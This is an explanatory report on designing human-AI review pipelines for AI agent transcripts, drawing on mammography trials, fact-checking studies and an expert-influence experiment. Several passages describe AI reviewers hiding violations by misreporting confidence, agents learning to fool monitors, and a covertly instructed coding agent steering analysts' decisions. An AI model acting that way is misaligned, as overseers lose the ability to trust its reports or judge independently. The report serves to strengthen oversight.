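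A company that mainly wants to catch AI errors can change one branch of the tree. If the person flags a transcript that the AI cleared, the transcript goes straight to investigation. Only transcripts flagged by the AI alone go to a tie-breaker. In the example with hard and easy violations, the first person catches about 8 of the AI's 20 misses. The ordinary tree would keep only 4 or 5 of those catches after the tie-break, while the modified tree would keep them all. The modified tree would also halve the number of tie-breaks, but with the false-alarm rates assumed above, it would produce 513 false alarms a week instead of 71.

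### Three roles for AI in breast screening

Breast screening has tested rules for combining judgments on a far larger scale than any other field. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. AI can replace a reader, check a radiologist's verdict afterwards, or determine how many people read the image.

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing each other's verdicts (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it, with access to the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Because all three verdicts were recorded, the researchers could later work out what each combination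 of readers would have found.

| Readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI sent 21% more cases to discussion, as expected if the AI and the radiologists found different images suspicious. The discussion removed the extra false alarms, so recalls fell by 4% even though 11 more cancers were found. This is the "either flags" rule, where a flag from either reader leads to further review. It lets a pipeline flag many cases and still apply a strict standard when deciding on them. The trial could not measure how many cancers each combination missed, because only women with a flagged mammogram had further tests.

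Germany's PRAIM study used AI partly as a safety net. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labelled the least suspicious images "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the images it rated most suspicious, it showed nothing unless the radiologist judged the image unsuspicious. It then displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

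PRAIM thus combined two orders, showing radiologists the AI's "all clear" before they judged and its strongest warnings only afterwards. Even when the warnings came afterwards, the radiologists' first judgment was not completely blind, because the missing "normal" label was a hint. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images labelled normal and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones, so the label may have reduced their scrutiny. They still sent some images labelled normal for further checks, which found 20 cancers.

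The safety net raised 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those 204 were about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group, though the second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and radiologists chose for each image whether to use the AI, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

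In the running example, this kind of safety net would raise about 502 alerts a week for transcripts that the AI flagged but the first reviewer cleared. Those alerts would cover 36 of the 40 violations that the reviewer missed. The same reviewer would handle them, which is cheaper than calling in a second person, but that reviewer has already committed to "no violation".

The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, compared AI triage with standard reading by two radiologists in nearly 106,000 women. One radiologist read the images that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading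 work by 44%.

MASAI's final results, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), include interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance (the ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18), but the trial aimed to show only that AI was not substantially worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

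The best evidence in this field therefore comes from a procedure in which radiologists saw the AI's findings. It shows that a pipeline can do well without blind judgments when the AI is good at the task. It does not show that blinding would have done worse, because no group in MASAI used an AI as an independent reader, and it does not measure how often the radiologists corrected the AI. In both PRAIM and MASAI, the AI looked for disease in images, so neither study tested it against an opponent trying to avoid detection.

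The AI's threshold needs regular checks wherever the AI comes in the reading order, because a small error can send many extra cases to the tie-breakers. Dembrower and colleagues used older images to set a threshold meant to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, but the margin in the trial was 4%. In a British study of 9,266 current cases, described by O'Hare of Imperial College London, the AI recalled more women than the researchers had planned. After the researchers adjusted it, it still recalled more than the human readers did.

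### Whether the tie-breaker should be blind

Tie-breakers in breast screening usually know what the earlier readers decided. In the Danish programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the third reader could see both verdicts and was sometimes also the second reader, whose judgment then effectively counted twice. The simulated tie-breakers in *Beyond AI advice* had not seen any verdicts, so the tree's measured advantage applies only to blind tie-breakers.

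ScreenTrustCAD provides evidence that tie-breakers who know whether a flag came from the AI or a radiologist treat the two differently. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared mammograms flagged only by the AI with those flagged only by one radiologist. Each mammogram had one vote for suspicion and two against.

| Flagged by | Cases | Recalled after discussion | Cancers among those recalled |
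|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |

The AI's flags led to a third as many recalls and twice as many cancers detected. The trial's researchers suggested that knowing two colleagues had found nothing made radiologists less likely to decide on a recall during the discussion. But according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they acknowledged that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case a blind tie-breaker would have dismissed many of them too. The important group is the 1,800 women who were not recalled after the discussion, and only follow-up can show how many of them had cancer.

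A British study had that follow-up. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's verdict with an AI's. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then settled the cases that needed a decision, and they could see the earlier verdicts and the areas the AI had marked. Overall, the AI version was about as accurate as two human readers. It needed 53% more tie-breaks but reduced total reading time by an estimated 40%.

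Before the tie-break, one person and the AI together had flagged 32% of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screenings and 34% of those found at the next screening. After people settled the disagreements, only 9% and 8% were still flagged, so nearly all of the AI's advantage over two human readers, whose rates were 6% and 5.5%, disappeared.

The tie-breakers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, so for each cancer they dismissed, they spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall. Some of their mistakes were reasonable. Among the cancers whose location the researchers knew, the AI had marked the right place in 48 and only the wrong place in 36. Readers who checked the marked area in those 36 cases would have found nothing there. Many readers also had the woman's earlier mammograms, which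 the AI did not use, and may have been reassured to see no change.

An AI can correctly flag a transcript for the wrong reason. It may cite line 212, which is harmless, when the violation is on line 640. A tie-breaker who starts from the cited line will probably clear the transcript, while one who reads the whole transcript first might find the violation.

None of these studies compared blind and informed tie-breakers, so the evidence for blinding is still indirect. EDITH, a British trial of several AI tools at 30 sites, may help. O'Hare quotes the radiologist Fiona Gilbert, who expects the work on tie-breaking to inform how EDITH handles cases that the AI flags and a person clears. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the news that the trial would start recruiting.

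Blinding the first two judges also matters, because a tie-breaker can act only on disagreements that reach them. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the first reader's verdict copied some decisions to recall patients. Those cases bypassed the tie-break, which led to more false alarms. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, some British reporting systems let second readers choose to reveal the first verdict. An oversight pipeline should not allow this.

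The company can get both an independent third vote and an informed decision by giving the tie-breaker two steps.

> Tie-breaker reads the frozen case file → records a blind verdict → sees both earlier verdicts and their reasons → confirms or changes the verdict

The blind verdict decides the case unless the tie-breaker changes it, and withdrawing a flag requires the same explanation as in a round of revision. In the first step, the screen should not show who raised the flag. A tie-breaker who receives only disputed transcripts will still know that someone flagged each one, and that about 5% of them contain a violation instead of the usual 2%. Mixing in transcripts on which the first two judges agreed would hide this, but the tie-breaker would have more to read.

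## Choosing which cases people judge, and testing the reviewers

A rule for combining human and AI verdicts needs both, but people cannot read every transcript. At five minutes each, the 10,000 weekly transcripts in the running example would take 833 hours to read. Most companies therefore use the AI to choose which transcripts people see. This can harm independence more than a leaked verdict, because people never judge the transcripts that the AI doesn't choose.

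### Blind verdicts on cases the AI selected

Suppose people read only the 670 transcripts a week that the AI flags, working from the raw logs without seeing the AI's reasons or confidence. They remove most of the AI's false alarms, but nobody reads the other 9,330 transcripts, so the 20 violations that the AI missed go through. The company is in effect acting only if both the AI and a reviewer flag a transcript, a rule that misses 56 violations a week in total.

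The logs from such a queue also overstate reviewers' ability to catch violations. In the earlier example with 150 easy and 50 hard violations, a person reading the flagged transcripts would catch 84% of the violations among them. The same person would catch only 42% of the 20 violations that the AI missed, because most of those are hard. The company cannot measure that 42%, or how strongly the person's errors correlate with the AI's, from a queue that contains none of the AI's misses.

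An AI can also select which parts of a case a person judges. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This helped with questions about long documents but added nothing on three sets of deception tests. The model had divided the conversations by topic, for example into questions about gardening advice. None of the questions was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so a reviewer could answer them all correctly and still miss the deception.

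### The case against collecting human judgments everywhere

The obvious remedy is to collect a blind human verdict on every case, or on as many as the company can afford. The strongest argument against this comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues. They argue that people should judge only the cases where the AI is uncertain, and that their assessments of the rest add almost nothing.

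Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. The argument requires x to be calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 really are true. An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The researchers define V(x) as the chance that a person who has been told x classifies the statement correctly. The best policy for accuracy compares the two:

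> if V(x) > max(x, 1 − x), a person decides; otherwise the AI decides

A person who used the AI's probability sensibly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. In practice, people do worse when they trust their own information too much, and those are the cases to automate.

The shape of V also determines what to tell people about the cases they receive. If V is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, showing people the exact probability is at least as good as showing them a vague one. Once a company has estimated V, it can predict the accuracy of policies that nobody has tried.

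Those predictions assume that a person's accuracy depends on the AI's message only through x. Being told 0.7 must have the same effect as being told that the AI's probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The assumption fails if the same cases are easy for people and the AI, because x is then also related to how hard the case is for the person.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with the AI's probability and a link to a Google search on the screen. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning another $20. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. When its probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time. When it was 0.81, they were right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. The researchers concluded that people should decide when the AI's probability is between 0.33 and 0.69,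 and the AI should decide the rest.

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy expected from stage one | Accuracy in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see a low, middling or high probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
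| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so letting people decide the uncertain cases added 1.6 points. People took 48 seconds per statement when they judged everything unaided, but only 16 to 20 seconds on average over all statements under the two policies with automation.

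To test whether the policy wasted human information, the researchers calculated the best possible way of combining the AI's probabilities with those the participants reported. This combination reached 75.3%, against 74.9% for the best policy in the table. They conclude that feeding people's assessments into a formula would bring a negligible gain.

However, participants had already seen the AI's probability when they gave those assessments, so the calculation does not test blind assessments. A later part of the study comes closer by using the answers of people who worked without the AI to estimate what they knew independently. It finds that an ideal combination would beat AI-assisted participants by 2.2 points. That implies an accuracy of about 75.5%, only half a point better than the best policy.

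Blind assessments were nearly independent of the AI's, with correlations of 0.20 on false statements and 0.13 on true ones, but they added little because the participants lacked skill. Unaided, they were right 68.9% of the time, while answering "true" to everything would have scored about 65%. An experienced reviewer who knows the company's systems could contribute more.

The last two rows of the table show that hiding the AI's probability on the delegated cases lowered performance by 0.2 points, which is not a significant difference. The study therefore supports having people judge only some cases, but gives no reason to show them the AI's answer on those cases.

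### The estimate for a 2026 model

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly with web access. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. On most of those statements, people and the AI would do about equally well. If people made every decision and could see Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

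These are predictions based on how people responded to GPT-4o in 2024, and they rely on imperfect labels. The researchers checked 20 of the cases where Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that share held across all the disagreements, faulty labels would account for about 8 of the 13.6 points of apparent error. A gain of 0.4 points is too small to measure reliably with such labels.

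In the running example, delegating 13.9% of transcripts to people would cut reading from 833 hours a week to about 116. That is a strong case for the method if a company only wants average accuracy. But because violations are rare, a rule that maximises accuracy will clear many transcripts that a careful company would want read. If 1,000 transcripts each have a 4% chance of containing a violation, clearing them all unread would produce 40 errors on average. A reviewer with the usual error rates would make 56, so the rule clears them all. But the reviewer's errors would be 8 missed violations and 48 false alarms, and the reviewer would catch the other 32 violations. The method can accommodate other goals, and a company using it for oversight should give a missed violation as much weight as several false alarms.

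### Routing by confidence, and evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found a larger benefit from sending uncertain cases to people. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. Careful raters had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of the 50 judgments that agreed with that verdict.

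The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of paid raters working without it. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters did better, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same data, which exaggerates the gain somewhat, but combining the verdicts this way beat the AI alone at every threshold in a fairly wide range.

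They then tested nine ways to help raters with the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected avoided this problem. With this evidence, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. The whole procedure reached 91.3% accuracy with majority votes from raters who saw this evidence. Some of that last improvement may come from practice, since many of the raters had done the task before.

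A rater who sees the AI's evidence but not its verdict still judges blind, but the AI can influence the judgment through the evidence it retrieves. If it never retrieves the log entry that proves a violation, both the AI and the rater will miss the violation. For transcripts, suitable evidence would be the rule in question, the agent's permissions and the full text of any file it changed, but not a list of suspicious lines, which would reveal the verdict.

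### When the AI's confidence misleads

For routing, the AI's confidence has to be calibrated and also higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. In the running example, an AI that gave every transcript a 2% chance of containing a violation would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help decide which transcripts people should read. Researchers measure the second property with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

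On the deception tests used by Xu and colleagues, the task closest to oversight, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5). Across all their tasks, routing by confidence was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference the study was far too small to confirm. Routing also had little room to improve accuracy, because the AI was wrong and the majority of human raters right on only 8.9% of all items.

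Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement. People were right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrong on 12.7% of their safety-related items, so a router that always chose the right judge would have reached 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Real routers achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, even the best routing rule for each, chosen afterwards, was on average 0.3 points worse than the better of the two judges alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was informative, with an AUROC of 0.73, but evidently not enough to make routing work. Routing by confidence also never sends people the AI's confident errors.

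Checking the AI's confidence requires knowing the right answers. The fact-checkers had a database of them, but an oversight team mostly knows about the violations it has caught. Of the 9,330 transcripts that the AI cleared, 1 in 467 contains a violation. If people read only flagged transcripts, the team will record none of these violations, and an AI that gives every cleared transcript a zero chance of a violation will seem perfectly calibrated on them.

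Nobody in the fact-checking experiments stood to gain from fooling the AI, and the AI had no stake in the outcome. In agent monitoring, however, an agent could learn what makes the reviewing model confident that a transcript is clean. Jain and colleagues also warn that AI raters might learn to sabotage the rating process. Under confidence routing, an AI reviewer could hide a violation by reporting that it was sure the transcript was clean. Good calibration in the past doesn't rule this out, because the AI could report its confidence honestly except in the few cases where it was hiding a violation. People should therefore read some cases chosen by a method that neither the agent nor the AI reviewer can predict.

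### A random sample of what the AI cleared

The simplest such method is to draw a random sample of the transcripts the AI cleared and mix them with those it flagged. Reviewers judge them all without knowing which are which. The company then gets human verdicts on some of the transcripts the AI wrongly cleared, and reviewers can no longer tell what the AI decided from a transcript's presence in the queue.

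When violations are rare, though, a random sample finds very few of them. A sample of 1,000 cleared transcripts takes 83 hours to read and contains about two missed violations, with a 12% chance of containing none. Even if reviewers never overlooked a violation and found none in the sample, the AI could still be missing up to 28 a week, at the 95% confidence level. At 50 transcripts a week, the number reported for Anthropic's routine monitoring, a random sample would include about one missed violation every nine weeks.

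A decline in the AI's accuracy would also take a long time to detect. If its misses doubled from 20 to 40 a week, the weekly sample would contain about four on average, but one week in five it would still contain two or fewer, so the company needs to add up results over months. At 20 misses a week, ten weekly samples would contain about 21 missed violations, and reviewers who catch 80% would find 17. Dividing 17 by 0.8 and scaling up to all cleared transcripts gives an estimate of 20 misses a week, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 12 to 32.

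Reviewers' time is better used by sampling more heavily where the AI's confidence was lower. If half of the AI's misses were among the 1,000 cleared transcripts it rated most suspicious, reading those would uncover up to 10 violations instead of two. The company can still estimate the total number of misses if it chooses at random within each group and weights each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a transcript with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. But every cleared transcript needs some chance of selection, including those the AI cleared with high confidence, or reviewers won't find the mistakes among them.

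### Seeded cases

A seeded case is one the company already knows the answer to and places in the queue to test its reviewers. Because the company knows which of these cases are violations, it can measure in weeks a catch rate that would take years to measure with random samples.

It still needs a good number of them. Suppose the company wants to know whether showing the AI's verdict lowers the catch rate from 80% to 70%. For a comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of seeded cases per group is:

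> 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With this constant, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take 290 cases per group, or 580 in total. At 50 seeded cases a week, that would take 12 weeks and about 48 hours of reading. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take only about 80 cases per group.

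The choice of test cases matters as much as the number. Violations the AI has already caught are the most convenient to reuse, but reviewers can spot them more easily than the ones it misses. In the example with easy and hard violations, testing reviewers on these cases would suggest that they catch 84% of violations, when they caught only 42% of those the AI missed. A company that used the higher figure to estimate the AI's misses from random samples would conclude that it missed about 10 violations a week instead of 20. Better test cases are violations found in other ways, such as through customer complaints, and transcripts that staff write to try to get past the AI.

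Seeding cases also changes the reviewers' work. Adding 50 seeded violations to 1,000 cleared transcripts raises the number of violations from 2 to 52, and reviewers who find a violation every hour may stay more alert than those who find none all week. Reviewers may also learn to recognise invented transcripts by their style. The catch rate on seeded violations is therefore probably an upper limit on the catch rate for real ones. The company should tell reviewers that seeded cases exist, without saying which they are, and keep those cases out of its statistics on real cases and away from any system that could suspend an agent.

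Testing the AI with the same cases shows whether it has got worse. Reviewers' impressions are a poor substitute, since most physicians in the heart-sound trial did not notice even a drastic decline in the AI's performance.

### Signs that reviewers are copying

When reviewers record a verdict before seeing the AI's, their switch rate is the share of disagreements in which they then adopt the AI's verdict. A high rate is reasonable when the AI is usually right, but it is a warning sign if reviewers switch about as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants came close to this on the income task, switching to a single AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. Comparing the two rates requires cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong.

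For severity scores, the equivalent measure is the weight of advice, which is how far reviewers move towards the AI's score. The company should compare it with the best weight, given how accurate the reviewers and the AI are. An average weight well above the best one suggests copying, and so does a cluster of scores exactly equal to the AI's. The average alone can mislead, because half the reviewers may be copying the AI while the other half ignore it.

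Error correlation (φ) is harder to interpret. Even blind verdicts can have some, and φ can be higher for the final verdicts even when reviewers use the AI perfectly. Suppose a person and an AI err independently. The person then sees the AI's verdicts, accepts all 36 correct flags that the person had missed, and keeps all their own flags. The person now misses only the 4 violations that the AI also missed, yet φ has risen from 0 to 0.43. The company should therefore also count the cases that both judges get wrong. If that number goes up after the reveal, reviewers have adopted some of the AI's mistakes.

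The data from Shi and colleagues look like copying on both counts. Unaided raters and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items. For raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, the share was about 28%, and their correlation with Sonnet (φ) was about 0.62 instead of 0.39, roughly the correlation between two AI models. Routing, which combined individual raters' answers with Sonnet's according to confidence, was still 7.2 points less accurate with assisted raters than with unaided raters on the items Sonnet got wrong.

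Time per case is the easiest of these measures to collect, since the software can record it without knowing any right answers. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. This effect became well known through an older experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability, which was already known from the applicants' test scores. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others had one that was right about 75%, and all of them knew which they had. Those with the better AI followed it more often, spent less time on each application and were less accurate.

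The loss of accuracy was significant only when the scale included the recruiters' confidence, not for the plain decision to interview or reject. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing the AI's probability reduced several measures of effort by 9% to 11% but hardly affected the quality of people's own information. Faster reviews therefore don't prove that reviewers are copying the AI, especially if it has pointed them to the right lines. They are concerning if reviewers also catch fewer of the seeded violations that the AI cleared.

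### Randomising the order

None of these measures shows what would have happened under a different order. To estimate this, the company can have the software randomly choose, for each transcript, whether the reviewer sees the AI's verdict before or after recording their own. The difference in final accuracy between the two orders estimates g, the gain from judging first, on transcripts where the AI is wrong, and l, the loss from judging first, on transcripts where it is right. Together, g and l determine how often the AI has to be wrong before judging first improves overall accuracy.

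The AI misses only 20 violations a week, so ordinary work will not provide enough of them. Seeded violations that the AI actually cleared can supply the rest. About 290 in each order would be enough to detect a 10-point gain if the catch rate is around 70% to 80%. A loss is likely to be smaller, so measuring it takes more cases. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% on violations that the AI flagged would take about 2,900 in each order.

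It is better for every reviewer to work in both orders. If each works in only one, a difference between the orders may just reflect who was in which group, and verdicts from the same person are not independent evidence. By the formula for the effective number of judges, 29 verdicts by one reviewer that correlate at just 0.05 are worth about 12 independent ones. However, habits can carry over from one order to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore gave each participant the five policies in random order, then checked that the results held when they used only the first policy each person had met. A company could similarly switch reviewers between orders every week and analyze the first week separately.

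The result will not hold indefinitely. Between the first and last rounds of the DeepMind experiments, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By the last round, the AI's evidence no longer helped raters on the uncertain sentences, and showing them its full reasoning with a verdict and confidence level made them less accurate. A company that has chosen an order should keep randomising the order for a small share of transcripts, so that it notices if a new model or more experienced reviewers change which order works best.

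## Records, responsibility and the law

After an incident, the first verdicts that a company uses to test its reviewers also help an investigator work out who decided what. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's data, and an AI and a reviewer had both cleared the transcript. The reviewer's final signature proves that an identified person accepted "no violation", but it doesn't show whether that person read the transcript and found nothing, or suspected a violation and dropped the suspicion after seeing the AI's verdict.

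A verdict stored before the reviewer sees the AI's verdict shows whether the reviewer missed a violation or flagged it and then withdrew the flag. In the running example, if human and AI errors are independent, a reviewer judging blind catches 16 of the 20 violations that the AI misses. If the reviewer kept only half of those catches after seeing the AI's verdicts, both judges would clear 12 violations. The reviewer would have missed 4 of them and withdrawn flags on the other 8. If the company kept only signatures, all 12 records would look the same. Better training might help with the 4, but the 8 call for a change in what reviewers see or in how easily they can withdraw a flag.

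A timestamp proves only that the reviewer's verdict came before the pipeline displayed the AI's answer. The reviewer may still have asked a chatbot on a phone, or submitted "no violation" without reading past the first screen. The log should therefore also record what the reviewer opened and for how long.

Asking reviewers afterwards what influenced them is a poor substitute, because people often don't know or won't admit it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they anchored on the prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

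### Analysts who followed a coin flip

A trial published in October 2026 tested whether experts' own accounts reveal an AI's influence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces the trial, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the details. Fifty analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or end it.

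The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes before and after farms enrolled | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

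These choices mattered because each could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Another coin flip set its view on the final recommendation. Participants did not know this, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none guessed.

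On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched, 53 points more than when it agreed. The 60% figure is probably based on few cases. The agent stated its view first on 77% of the 200 decisions, so participants can have spoken first on no more than about 46, and the coin flips would have made the agent disagree with them on roughly half of those.

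The analysts switched far more often than the veterinary radiologists described earlier, who hardly ever changed a provisional verdict. The radiologists had recorded a verdict on each finding, while the analysts had voiced an opinion in a conversation. The analysts also faced questions with no wrong answer and an agent that argued its case. Whatever the reason, a record of the analysts' first opinions would have revealed the reversals, though it might not have prevented them.

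Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The other 85% were not necessarily unaware of its influence, since people asked to justify a method naturally give reasons without saying where they came from. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. An investigator reading their explanations could not have told which decisions the agent had settled.

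*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) draws the same conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI. It adds that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. An error check would not find the problem, because neither of the options the author chose between was an error.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was harder to see. Its view on whether to extend or end the service shifted recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Yet in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned views alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Participants' earlier choices had largely determined their recommendation. An oversight pipeline that stores only a reviewer's first overall verdict could miss the same kind of influence. If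 an AI has already told the reviewer that a folder was within the permissions of the agent under review, the reviewer's verdict on the transcript may follow from that. The form should therefore also record the reviewer's answers to such questions before the AI gives its own.

The trial probably overstates the influence of an ordinary agent, because the researchers instructed theirs to take a side. But an agent without instructions is not neutral either. In a separate check, one chose the same five options in 91% of runs. KIberblick also notes that the trial used only one task, with invented data, and that the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started.

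If many reviewers use the same model, such preferences can look like independent agreement. Suppose two analysts each follow their agent 86% of the time and otherwise decide independently. They would agree on 76% of decisions if their agents leaned the same way, and on 24% if the agents leaned opposite ways. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, including in AI safety reviews.

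Taking the agent away would mean slower work and more flawed analyses. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% (about 6 of 11) had serious flaws, compared with 6% (about 3 of 50) of those done with AI. The median times were 90 and 65 minutes. The comparison is weak because, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI. The researchers suggest keeping the agent but having it ask for the user's view first, or present the best argument for each option.

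### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists already have a "linear" procedure for recording a judgment before they see information that could influence it. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, which is often smudged or incomplete, with a clean print from a suspect. An examiner who sees the clean print first may start to find its features in the smudges. The FBI made this kind of error in 2004, when it matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved towards a linear procedure partly because official investigators found circular reasoning behind the mistake.

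Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, written with four other researchers, set out the version known as linear sequential unmasking:

> Examiner analyses the crime-scene mark alone → documents the analysis and a confidence level → sees the suspect's print → revises within limits → logs every change

An earlier version, from 2008, let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues considered this too loose, because documenting a change makes possible bias easier to see but does not prevent it. But they did not want to forbid changes, since the suspect's print can alert an examiner to a real oversight.

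They propose several ways to limit revision. A laboratory could cap the share of the analysis that an examiner may change, or let examiners add to it but not delete from it. The second option resembles a rule that makes a flag harder to withdraw than to add. The limit could also depend on the examiner's confidence. Examiners could revise a feature they had marked as doubtful if they explained the change, but changes to a feature they had marked as certain could be forbidden or sent to another examiner for blind review.

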